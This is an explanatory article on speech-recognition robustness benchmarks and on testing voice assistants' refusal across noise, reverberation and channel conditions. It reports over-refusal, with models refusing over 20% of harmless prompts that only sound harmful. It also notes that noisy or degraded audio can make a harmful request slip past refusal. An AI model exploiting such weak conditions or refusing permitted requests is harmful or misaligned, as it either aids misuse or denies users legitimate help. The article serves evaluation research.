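# Noise-robust speech recognition and the training of refusal across acoustic conditions

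## Spoken requests, acoustic conditions and refusal

Voice assistants answer spoken requests with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text or speech in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Most of the training examples are written text, and the spoken ones are often clean, computer-generated speech. But people talk to the assistants in kitchens and cars, over telephone lines and from across a room. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

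Decades ago, developers of speech recognition, which turns speech into text, faced the same gap between training and use. They responded by training on speech from many acoustic conditions and reporting test results for each condition separately. An acoustic condition is the combination of noise, room, distance, microphone and transmission line through which speech reaches a system.

Speech recognisers still make far more errors in noisy rooms than on clean speech. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading systems on the same sentences in several conditions. On average, the systems got 4.4% of words wrong on clean speech recorded close to the microphone, and 41.3% wrong when the talker was across a furnished room with strong background noise. Error rates ranged from 3.8% to 5.4% on clean speech and from 28.4% to 57.0% in the noisy rooms, so the clean test alone would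 have missed large differences between systems.

It is unclear whether refusal needs the same varied training data and condition-by-condition tests as speech recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives some reason for worry, as it mentions anecdotal evidence of weaker safety under background noise and echo. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests on recordings from real users and on synthetic speech, and the company's red teamers (people who try to provoke failures) also tried distorted audio. The card doesn't report scores by acoustic condition. There is also a reasonable argument that refusal needs no special treatment, because an assistant that gets the words right can apply what it learned from text. The strength of that argument depends partly on how the assistant works.

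### Two ways to build a voice assistant

A cascade is a chain of separate models. In the original ChatGPT Voice, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The language model in a cascade receives only text. Transcription removes tone of voice and background sounds, and nothing in the text marks a misrecognised word as an error, but the developer has a transcript to inspect. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still offers this design, and lists the ability to run policy checks on the text before the assistant replies as one reason to choose it.

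A speech language model takes in audio directly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each summarise a short stretch of audio. An adapter, or projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model produces the answer. None of these steps requires a transcript, so a developer cannot simply read which request the model responded to.

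Some products mix the designs. GPT-Live, the model family that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT Voice in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time but hands harder questions to a separate model. A refusal can therefore come from either model.

A speech language model can be closer to a cascade internally than its design suggests. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared several speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its cascade when sorting news stories by topic (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found in five models that the tendency to refuse depends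 mostly on the layers of the text model, which had its safety training before the speech front end was attached.

Both results favour the view that refusal learned from text carries over to speech, but two others count against it. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave two speech language models the same harmful requests as text and as clean synthetic speech. From text to speech, safety performance fell by about 22% in relative terms for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. Billa's near-equivalence also did not hold under babble, the sound of many people talking at once. With babble as powerful as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash (now an old model) lost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while a cascade with the recogniser Whisper lost 2.6. This test measured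 sentiment judgement rather than refusal, so it shows only that noise can disrupt the step from sound to meaning, on which refusal also depends.

### How developers train refusal

Refusal training usually begins with fine-tuning. The developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, shows it pairs of prompts and good answers, and adjusts the model so that those answers become more probable. In symbols, training minimises

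L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th piece of the desired answer, and π is the probability that the model gives to that piece after everything before it. To teach refusal, the developer mixes in harmful prompts whose desired answer is a refusal.

A small number of refusal examples can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 pairs of a harmful request and a refusal, all in text. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest resisted 75%. But the models also showed over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. They refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question.

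Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to similarities in how a model processes prompts. Training a model on one prompt makes it more likely to give the same answer to other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly it processes them internally. It processes harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful in similar ways, so refusal spreads from the first group to the second. By the same reasoning, a refusal learned from written requests should carry over to a noisy spoken request only to the extent that the model processes the two similarly, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

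The other common method is preference training. The model produces several answers, people or another model judge which are better, and further training makes the better ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version, which starts with fine-tuning and then uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics when the phrasing was neutral, but refused to give the same information when the phrasing sounded more malicious.

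For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to rewarding the answer itself. Each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A safe refusal that points the user somewhere useful might score h = 0.5 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model still refuses requests it cannot safely meet even in part, but for others it may now give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

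Spoken requests used to test refusal are usually written first and converted to speech afterwards. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models, earlier tests of over-refusal relied on text safety benchmarks converted into audio. *SARSteer* (2025) used a typical method, converting written harmful requests to speech with OpenAI's text-to-speech system. Speech made this way has not been recorded in a room or sent over a telephone line.

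### What happens to speech on its way to the model

Engineers describe the journey with a short equation:

y(t) = (h * x)(t) + n(t)

Here x is the speech as it leaves the mouth, h is the effect of the room and the channel, n is the noise, and y is the signal the system receives. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) uses an equation of this kind for each microphone, with an extra term for each additional talker.

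The star stands for convolution, which a click in a room can illustrate. The click reaches the microphone directly, then again later and more faintly after reflecting off the walls, ceiling and furniture. A recording of the click and its reflections is the room impulse response. Speech behaves like a long series of clicks of different strengths, each with its own reflections, and the microphone picks up the sum.

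This overlap is called reverberation. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues explain that reflections arriving within about 50 milliseconds help both listeners and recognisers, but later ones cause problems because they make the end of one sound run into the next. Recognisers typically analyse speech in windows of 25 to 128 milliseconds, while sound in a living room takes 300 to 700 milliseconds to die away, so a single vowel can smear across many windows.

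Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a thousandth of its original amplitude. It depends a good deal on the contents of the room. Saini and colleagues used one office in three states, with reverberation times of about 0.9 seconds when the brick walls were bare, 0.6 with furniture, and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels.

As a speaker moves away from the microphone, background noise and reverberation both become louder relative to the direct speech. The direct sound loses about half its amplitude each time the distance doubles, while noise at the microphone, such as a refrigerator's hum, stays the same and reverberation stays roughly the same. Noise masks the quietest parts of speech first, many of which are consonants. If the noise is another person talking, it also adds words that nobody addressed to the assistant.

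The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels. From amplitudes, the formula is

SNR = 20 log₁₀(speech amplitude / noise amplitude).

If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude (a kind of average size of the waveform) of 0.1 and the noise has one of 0.05, their ratio is 2, which is 20 log₁₀(2), or about 6 dB. Doubling the noise to 0.1 makes the ratio 1, or 0 dB, which means the speech and noise have equal power. Doubling the noise again gives about −6 dB.

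At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 6 dB, speech has four times the power of the noise, yet Saini and colleagues place that level at the top of their worst band, which runs from −2 to 6 dB and had an error rate of 41.3%. Average error rates were 20.5% between 8 and 12 dB, and 10.1% at 14 dB or more. The recordings also contain reverberation, so noise is not the only cause of the errors. Saini and colleagues calculate SNR at the microphone, after the room has affected the sound, and only while the person is speaking. They found that the ratio of speech to noise at their sources was a poor predictor of the ratio at the microphone.

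After travelling through the air, speech passes through the channel: the microphone, the transmission line and the codec, which is software that compresses audio for sending. A change in any of these between training and use is a channel shift. The simplest example is a change in bandwidth. A system that samples sound 8,000 times a second cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz. *Wideband embedded extension for G.711 pulse code modulation* (2008), a telephone standard from the International Telecommunication Union, covers frequencies up to 4,000 Hz at that sampling rate and up to 7,000 Hz at twice the rate. Most of the energy in consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000 Hz, so a line limited to 4,000 Hz loses much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f".

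Codecs discard detail to save data, and at low data rates the loss becomes audible. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a bad connection by heavily compressing audio with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. Real connections also lose packets, the small pieces of data that carry speech over a network. When the network is congested, some packets arrive too late and the receiver drops them. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for spoken language models, includes speech with 10% to 50% of its packets missing.

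The equation can include a fixed frequency limit in h, but not compression or packet loss, because these act on the speech and noise after they are mixed. *From Continuous to Discrete* (2025), a paper on repairing damaged speech, models packet loss by setting the signal to zero for the missing intervals. Such a gap can remove a whole word and leave the rest of the sentence clear, and the SNR of the remaining speech does not reflect the missing word.

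### Why refusal is not like transcription

A recogniser has to recover the words, while an assistant deciding whether to refuse has to work out what the person wants. Transcripts with the same word error rate can therefore lead to different decisions. If noise deletes one of the six words in the earlier question about the python process, the word error rate is one in six whichever word is lost. Losing "a" preserves the meaning, but losing "process" makes the question seem to be about killing a snake. Noise can also make a harmful request seem harmless by deleting the word that made the harm recognisable.

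Background sound sometimes carries information needed to interpret a request. The test items in *AOR-Bench* pair speech that sounds harmful in isolation with background audio that shows the request is innocent. A recogniser can ignore the background and still transcribe the speech perfectly, but an assistant that ignores it will wrongly refuse to help.

Refusal can also fail in two ways. Luo and colleagues distinguish under-refusal, where the model answers a harmful request, from over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless one. A developer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. A model that refused every request in a noisy room would never comply with a harmful one there, but it would be useless there. Word error rate is harder to game, since a recogniser that outputs nothing has an error rate of 100%. A model may also misunderstand a harmful request and reply with something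 irrelevant, which does no harm but is hardly a success for safety training. Aloufi and colleagues therefore score refusal only on requests that the model understood.

People who dictate a message will move closer or repeat themselves to help the recogniser, but some of the people who make harmful requests want the refusal to fail. Luo and colleagues classify stability under ordinary noise, reverberation and channel distortion separately from resistance to deliberate attack. This distinction is sensible for research but less clear in use, because anyone who finds a condition in which refusal happens to be weak can exploit it. An average over acoustic conditions fairly describes what most users of a recogniser will experience. For refusal, the worst condition deserves more weight than an average would give it, since a determined person can keep going back to it.

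## How speech recognition measured robustness

The practice of testing each acoustic condition separately developed from shared tests that speech recognition researchers have run since about 2000. Almost all of these tests measure word error rate.

### Counting the errors

To compute word error rate, a scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

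word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen lights at nine" and the recogniser outputs "and turn off the chicken lights nine". It has inserted "and", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and deleted "at". Three errors in seven spoken words give a word error rate of 43%. Because inserted words count, the rate can exceed 100%, as when a recogniser transcribes a long background conversation along with a short request. Some older papers instead report word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

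The total can rise for different reasons. *Model-based compensation of the additive noise for continuous speech recognition* (Segura, de la Torre and colleagues, 2001) tested a method that estimates the background noise and corrects for it. When the method was applied to a recogniser already trained on noisy speech, the share of correctly recognised words hardly changed, but word accuracy fell, mainly because the recogniser inserted more words. The method estimated the noise from the first tenth of a second of each recording, but by the end of the sentence the noise had typically changed by 2 dB, and in some sentences by more than 10 dB.

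### Aurora-2: seen noise, unseen noise and a new channel

The Aurora tests began as a way to choose among rival designs for an industry standard. In one approach to speech recognition on mobile phones, the phone reduces the sound to a compact set of numbers called features, and a server does the rest. The Aurora project set out to establish a worldwide standard for the phone's part of the work, according to ISLRN (2014), a registry of language datasets. The second version of the test data added both noises absent from training and a test of channel distortion, according to ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0*.

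Hirsch and Pearce described this version, Aurora-2, in 2000. The task is to recognise strings of spoken English digits. The speech comes from clean recordings, to which Hirsch and Pearce added noise at SNRs of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB. At −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. The test has three parts:

- Set A uses the noises that also appear in the noisy training data: subway, babble, car and exhibition hall.
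- Set B uses four others: restaurant, street, airport and train station.
- Set C takes some of the noises from both sets and passes the sound through an extra filter, which imitates a change of channel.

Sets A and B each contain 4,004 utterances at every noise level, split evenly among the four noises, according to *Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection* (2022). That is about 1,000 utterances for each combination of noise and level, enough to plot errors against SNR for each noise.

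Segura and colleagues give the reference results, averaged over the levels from 0 to 20 dB. Converted to word error rates, they are:

| Training data | Set A (seen noises) | Set B (unseen noises) | Set C (changed channel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean speech only | 38.7% | 44.3% | 33.9% |
| Clean and noisy speech | 12.2% | 13.7% | 16.2% |

Comparing scores along a row can mislead because set C has a different selection of noises, and some noises are harder than others. The recogniser trained on clean speech did best on set C, even though a changed channel does not make speech easier to recognise. Comparing scores down a column avoids this problem because the test stays the same and only the training changes. Noisy training data removed 68% of the errors on set A, 69% on set B and 52% on set C, so the benefit carried over fully to the unseen noises but only partly to the new channel.

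The unseen noises were not very different from the seen ones, though. Droppo and Acero (2005), in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, point out that the noises in set B come from other sources but have similar long-term spectra, meaning a similar balance of low and high frequencies. Their unmodified recogniser had error rates of 7.16% on set A and 7.38% on set B.

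Even this mild version of an unseen condition helped reveal overfitting. Droppo and Acero trained a correction for noisy features in repeated rounds, each fitting it more closely to the noises in the training data. On set A, the largest version cut the error rate to 6.37% after three rounds. On set B, the best result was 7.21%, after one round, and by the fourth round most versions were worse than the uncorrected baseline. After four rounds every version still beat the baseline on set A, so a developer with only that set would have kept training. Droppo and Acero also warn that large gains on the noises a developer anticipated can hide small losses on others, so an average over all three sets would have been slower to reveal the problem.

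Aurora-2 is limited because a recogniser can tell most English digits apart by their vowels, which survive noise better than consonants do, and because the talkers spoke in quiet surroundings. According to Droppo and Deng's *Evaluation of SPLICE* (2002), Aurora-3 kept the digits but replaced the artificially added noise with realistic noise. Aurora-4 moved to full sentences.

### Aurora-4: when two problems combine

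Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, built Aurora-4 from recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Each talker spoke into two microphones at once, the same close-talking headset every time and a second microphone that varied. In the test data, the second microphone was one of three models, including a telephone handset that limited the speech to telephone bandwidth.

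Hirsch took 330 test sentences in both recordings, kept one clean copy of each, and made six noisy copies, one each with car, babble, restaurant, street, airport and train station noise. The SNR of each noisy sentence is random, between 5 and 15 dB. This gives 14 test sets, which researchers usually group into four subsets: clean speech (A), noise (B), the other microphone (C), and both changes together (D).

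Because the subsets all contain the same sentences, comparing them shows that the harm from noise and the harm from a new microphone do not simply add up. Aurora-2 did not allow this comparison. The table shows results for three neural recognisers trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech from both kinds of microphone. The results come from *Leveraging Deep Neural Network Activation Entropy to cope with Unseen Data* (Mitra and Franco, 2017), *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) and *Multi-Scale Octave Convolutions for Robust Speech Recognition* (Rownicka, Bell and Renals, 2019).

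| Recogniser | A: clean | B: noise | C: other microphone | D: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitra and Franco | 2.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 18.1% |
| Rownicka and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% |

In the last row, noise alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the error rate and the other microphone alone adds 2.0, but the two together add 12.3. In all three rows, the combined increase is between two and three times the sum of the separate increases. This is probably because a narrower or duller recording leaves the recogniser with fewer spare cues when noise masks some of them. Testing noise and microphones separately and adding the results would therefore badly underestimate the error rate for a person using a cheap handset in a restaurant.

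Sun and colleagues also show that a training method can reduce errors in one condition while increasing them in another. They trained a recogniser on speech altered slightly in the direction that most increased the recogniser's error. This training cut the error rate on subset D from 18.1% to 14.8%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.2% to 3.5%. The overall average fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, but clean speech has little effect on that average because 12 of the 14 test sets contain noise.

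In older systems, changing the microphone could greatly increase errors on its own. Parihar and Picone's *Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluations* reports that a baseline recogniser trained on clean data got 15.4% of words wrong through the headset microphone and 36.6% wrong through the second microphone, with no added noise. The baseline did not compensate for the channel. Two industry groups submitted designs that did, and the error rates of those designs rose less, from 17.1% to 27.5% and from 14.5% to 24.3%.

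### Real rooms, unfamiliar conditions and live talkers

Aurora-4 adds noise digitally to quiet recordings and does not test reverberation. Aurora-5 later added hands-free speech in noisy rooms and transmission over a mobile network. The REVERB, ASpIRE and CHiME challenges used more realistic conditions.

The REVERB challenge of 2014 tested speech in reverberant rooms. Its simulated data combined clean sentences with room impulse responses and background noise, while its real data came from people reading sentences aloud in a noisy, reverberant room. Mitra and Franco used this data to test a recogniser on a kind of distortion absent from its training. They had trained the recogniser on Aurora-4, which includes six types of noise and many microphones, and its average error rate there was 9.2%. On REVERB's real recordings, it got 46.9% of words wrong.

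Part of that increase could have come from the difficulty of the recordings rather than from the lack of reverberation in training. To separate the two, Mitra and Franco trained a second version on the Aurora-4 data together with REVERB's simulated reverberant speech. Its error rate on the real recordings was 21.2%. The recordings were therefore hard even for a recogniser trained on reverberant speech, but more than half of the first version's errors came from the lack of such speech in its training, which the variety of noises and microphones in Aurora-4 had not made up for.

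The same experiment shows that simulated test speech can make a system look more robust than it is. Training on reverberant data cut the error rate on REVERB's simulated test speech from 37.8% to 10.0%, a reduction of 74%. On the real recordings, the reduction was 55%, and the remaining error rate was twice that on the simulated speech. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the talkers' distance from the microphone differed between the simulated and real parts.

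The rules of the ASpIRE challenge required a mismatch between training and test speech. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, asked competitors for recognisers that could train on telephone conversations and still work on distant microphones in noisy, reverberant rooms. Developers of new products often face a similar mismatch, because they have plenty of one kind of speech and their customers will supply another. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ASpIRE Development and Development Test Sets* (2017) contains about 226 hours of the distant-microphone speech, which the consortium recorded in 2009 and 2010 with native English speakers from around Philadelphia.

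The CHiME challenges have run since 2011 and focus on everyday environments (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, *The CHiME challenges*). For CHiME-3, people read sentences to a tablet computer on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. Later rounds did not use read speech. CHiME-6 uses recordings of 20 parties, and CHiME Challenge's *Track 2 / Data* lists two of them as the final test, with eight speakers and just over five hours of sound. These challenges are examples of deployment-matched evaluation, which tests systems in the conditions users will have, whether or not the training data covered them.

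### What CHiME-3 revealed about mismatch

CHiME-3 is unusual in pairing each real test recording with a simulated version. To make the simulated version, the organisers recorded the same talker reading the same sentence in a soundproof booth, added noise from the real recording at the same SNR, and imitated the talker's movement relative to the tablet. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) used these pairs in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* to find out when simulated data can replace real recordings.

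On the development data, which competitors use while building their systems, the standard neural recogniser had similar error rates for real speech (16.1%) and its simulated twin (14.3%). On the final test data, the rates were 33.4% and 21.5%. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the talkers. Those in the final test spoke less intelligibly in noisy places than in the booth, while those in the development data spoke about equally clearly in both. Adding noise to a quiet recording does not reproduce the effect of noise on how a person speaks.

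Simulated speech was still a good guide to which techniques worked, since most methods that reduced errors on it reduced them by a similar proportion on real speech. The clear exception was minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming, which combines several microphones to suppress as much sound as possible while leaving sound from the talker's direction untouched. On simulated development data, it cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.8%, the best result among five methods. On real data, its error rate was 18.2%, the worst of the five, while the best method reached 10.7%.

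The cause was a small omission in the simulation, which had the talker's voice reach the tablet from exactly one direction. In a real café, the voice also bounces off the table and nearby walls, which shifts its apparent direction slightly at each frequency, so the method cancelled some of the speech it was supposed to protect. A competitor who tested only on simulated speech would have chosen the method that did worst with real talkers.

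Vincent and colleagues then trained recognisers on speech from three of the four environments and tested them on the fourth. They compared these with a recogniser trained on the same amount of speech from all four. Leaving out buses raised the error rate on buses from 32.8% to 35.5%. For cafés it rose from 19.4% to 20.9%, for pedestrian areas from 13.5% to 15.7%, and for streets from 12.4% to 12.9%. They conclude that mismatched environments usually do some harm, but not much if the training data includes several other environments.

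That conclusion seems broadly right, though a little generous. The significance test compared the worst recogniser for each environment with the second worst, rather than with the one trained on all four. With only one training environment, the differences could also be large. A recogniser trained only on bus recordings got 33.3% of words wrong in cafés, against 23.2% for one trained on café recordings. Matched training was not always best. On buses, a recogniser trained on street recordings got 40.3% of words wrong, against 45.6% for one trained on bus recordings.

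Changing the microphone between training and testing mattered even less, and far less than where the test microphone pointed. Vincent and colleagues trained a recogniser on each of the tablet's six microphones in turn and tested it on all of them. Whichever microphone supplied the training data, the error rate stayed between 16.8% and 18.9% on one of the front microphones and between 64.5% and 75.5% on the one at the back.

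This can be reconciled with the jump from 15.4% to 36.6% in Aurora-4 because the experiments differed. The six CHiME-3 microphones were all on one tablet, and their frequency responses differed by at most about 5 dB, whereas Aurora-4 replaced a headset with other products, including a telephone handset. The CHiME-3 recognisers had also been trained on noisy speech. The mild results for environments do not extend to distant speech, because the talkers held the tablet 20 to 50 cm from their mouths and there was little reverberation. When Mitra and Franco introduced reverberation as a new condition, the error rate more than doubled.

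Vincent and colleagues tried to predict which mismatches matter by measuring how different two conditions sound. They built a statistical model of the noise in each recording and calculated how well it fitted the noise in the others. The fit had no meaningful relationship with the recognisers' error rates, so for now the only reliable way to find out how a recogniser performs in a new environment is to test it there.

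### Tests for general-purpose recognisers

The Aurora and CHiME tests came with their own training data, so researchers knew which conditions were new to a recogniser. Newer recognisers train on huge collections of speech from the internet, so it is harder to tell which conditions are new to them. Researchers responded by testing one model on many datasets.

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), trained recognisers on one public dataset and tested them on others. They found that success on a single dataset is a poor guide to success elsewhere, but that an average over enough datasets predicts performance on noisy real-world speech fairly well. The average is useful for choosing a recogniser, but it does not show in which conditions it will fail.

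Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They used a measure from image recognition called effective robustness, which compares a model's performance on unfamiliar data with the performance expected from its score on a reference test. Of two models with the same reference score, the one that makes fewer errors on the unfamiliar data has more effective robustness.

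The reference test was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Whisper and an older model, wav2vec 2.0, both got 2.7% of words wrong on its clean part. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 got an average of 29.3% wrong and Whisper 12.8%. On the party recordings of CHiME-6, wav2vec 2.0 got 65.8% wrong and Whisper 25.5%. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, wav2vec 2.0 got 28.3% wrong and Whisper 13.8%.

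The older model had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not, so the reference score came from a matched-condition evaluation for the older model and a mismatched one for Whisper. Some of Whisper's advantage in effective robustness therefore reflects the older model's advantage on LibriSpeech. This hardly matters to someone choosing a recogniser, since the LibriSpeech score was a bad basis for the choice either way.

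Radford and colleagues also added noise to LibriSpeech at different levels. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where there is very little noise, many models trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper. With pub noise at ratios below 10 dB, all of them did worse than Whisper. The ranking depended on the noise level, so a test at one level would not have shown the ranking at all the others.

*Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah, Noguero and colleagues (2024), returns to the Aurora approach of damaging recordings in controlled ways, but on a larger scale. It applies more than a hundred kinds of disturbance and measures the errors under each. Larger models tended to be more robust. Robustness also differed between English and Spanish speech and between men and women, which suggests that even the score for a single acoustic condition can average over groups for whom the recogniser works better or worse.

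Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2022, but the gap between clean and noisy conditions has not closed. In the 2026 tests by Saini and colleagues, the lowest error rate in noisy rooms was 28.4%, about ten times the rate that Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 had reached on clean audiobooks by 2022.

### Rules for testing

The first rule is to report a separate score for each acoustic condition, and to define conditions by more than their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In Parihar and Picone's Aurora-4 results, the better of the two industry designs, trained on clean data, got 22.1% of words wrong in car noise and 43.2% in restaurant noise, although the average SNR was 10 dB in both. Car noise is fairly steady, while restaurant noise is full of other people's speech. Combinations such as noise with a poor microphone also need their own scores.

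Some conditions should also stay out of both training and tuning. When Parihar and Picone tuned the other industry design on clean speech that matched its training data, its error rate on such speech fell from 16.1% to 14.9%, but its average error rate over all the test conditions rose from 38.4% to 40.5%. They suggest that the settings had become too specific to the clean condition. Tests built by other researchers are a convenient source of held-out conditions. *Multiple-hypothesis CTC-based semi-supervised adaptation of end-to-end speech recognition* (2021) tested recognisers trained on CHiME-4 with the noises from Aurora-4. But a held-out condition should differ from the training data in kind, as reverberation did for Mitra and Franco. Another recording of similar noise, as in Aurora-2's set B, is a much easier test.

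Real recordings are also necessary, though not for every condition. Simulation makes it practical to cover many noises, levels and rooms, and the CHiME-3 results suggest that it usually ranks techniques correctly. A smaller set of real recordings, ideally of the same sentences, can catch the exceptions. These recordings are especially important in tests of refusal, where the spoken requests are often synthetic, because a synthetic voice does not get louder, hurry or mumble as a person might on a noisy bus.

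Finally, matched and mismatched results are best reported together, because each is hard to interpret alone. When the two industry designs in Aurora-4 had only clean training data, the better one was significantly ahead on all 14 test sets. When both had also trained on noisy speech, it was significantly ahead on only two, so a matched comparison alone would have made the designs look almost equal. A mismatched score alone can also mislead. Rownicka and colleagues trained a recogniser on the combined signal of several distant microphones in meetings. It got 48.0% of words wrong on that kind of signal, 54.0% on a single distant microphone and 38.3% on headsets. It did best on the headset recordings despite the mismatch because they were much clearer.

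## How multi-condition training made recognisers robust

Multi-condition training teaches one recogniser from speech in many acoustic conditions. In Aurora-2's noise tests, training on noisy speech in this way removed about two-thirds of the errors. Recording and transcribing people in every kind of room would cost too much, so developers usually make the varied speech from clean recordings they already have, which is called data augmentation.

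### Making noisy speech from clean speech

The developer needs a clean recording and a correct transcript of it. A typical recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a room impulse response and convolve the speech with it, which adds that room's reverberation.
2. Choose a noise recording and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), scale the noise to reach that ratio, and add it to the speech.
3. Pass the mixture through a channel, such as a telephone filter or a codec.
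4. Pair the result with the original transcript and train on it.

To reach a chosen SNR, the developer multiplies the noise by

g = (speech amplitude / noise amplitude) × 10^(−SNR/20).

Suppose the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, the noise has an average amplitude of 0.05, and the target ratio is 10 dB. Then g = 2 × 0.316, or about 0.63, which reduces the noise amplitude to about 0.032. The room comes before the noise in this recipe because the relevant ratio is the one at the microphone, after the room has affected the speech. The channel comes last because a telephone line carries speech and noise together. A more careful simulation also gives the noise its own room impulse response, since noise from a source such as a television echoes too.

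Because of the fourth step, nobody has to transcribe the noisy version. This step assumes that the distortion leaves the correct transcript unchanged, which is true as long as the words are still audible. If a simulated bad connection removes a word completely, the transcript still contains it, and training rewards the recogniser for guessing the word from its context.

### The training objective

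Let xᵢ be the i-th clean recording and wᵢ its transcript. Let c stand for an acoustic condition, meaning one choice of room, noise, SNR and channel, and let T(xᵢ, c) be the recording after the recipe has applied that condition. Multi-condition training looks for the model settings θ that minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c q(c) × [−log p(wᵢ | T(xᵢ, c), θ)].

The part in square brackets is the loss for one recording in one condition, which is small when the model gives the correct transcript a high probability. N is the number of recordings. The weight q(c) is the share of the training data from condition c, so the expression is an average loss over recordings and conditions. With millions of possible conditions, nobody can compute the full sum, so developers draw a few conditions at random for each recording.

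The logarithm in the loss makes training favour even performance across conditions. Suppose a recogniser gives the correct transcript a probability of 0.9 on a clean copy and 0.1 on a noisy copy. Its losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. A recogniser that gives 0.5 on both copies has the same average probability but an average loss of 0.69. But the objective is still an average, and the developer sets the weights. If very noisy rooms make up 1% of the training data, a recogniser can do badly in them and still have a low total loss.

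In *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021) explain why such an objective helps with sounds absent from the training data. Ordinary training fits the model at isolated points, one for each recording. Augmentation replaces each point with a small neighbourhood of similar sounds that share a transcript. To a first approximation, training on a neighbourhood is the same as training on the average of the model's internal representations of the sounds in it. Features that vary between those sounds tend to cancel in the average, while shared features remain. The model therefore learns to give similar outputs for similar sounds, including some that were not in the training data. The argument gives little basis for predicting how the model handles sounds far outside every neighbourhood.

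### Multi-style training

An early version of multi-condition training varied how people spoke rather than the background noise. Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described it in a paper in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They wanted a recogniser that would work for people under stress or in loud noise, such as pilots. Recording people in those situations was impractical, so they trained the recogniser on speech in several styles that people could easily produce.

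The recogniser learned each word from five examples spoken by the person who would use it. Normal training used five examples of ordinary speech. Multi-style training used one example each of normal, fast, clear and loud speech, and one with the rising pitch of a question. Both methods used the same amount of speech, so any difference in results had to come from its variety. The test covered nine men and 35 aircraft words, many of which sounded alike, such as "go", "oh" and "no".

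The multi-style recogniser had an error rate of 4.6% on the styles it had trained on, compared with 18.4% after normal training. The second test used ordinary speech and six conditions that neither recogniser had trained on: slow, soft and angry speech, speech during a demanding manual task at two levels, and speech by people hearing loud noise through earphones. Multi-style training cut the error rate in this test from 20.7% to 9.8%, so the benefit extended to new conditions but was smaller.

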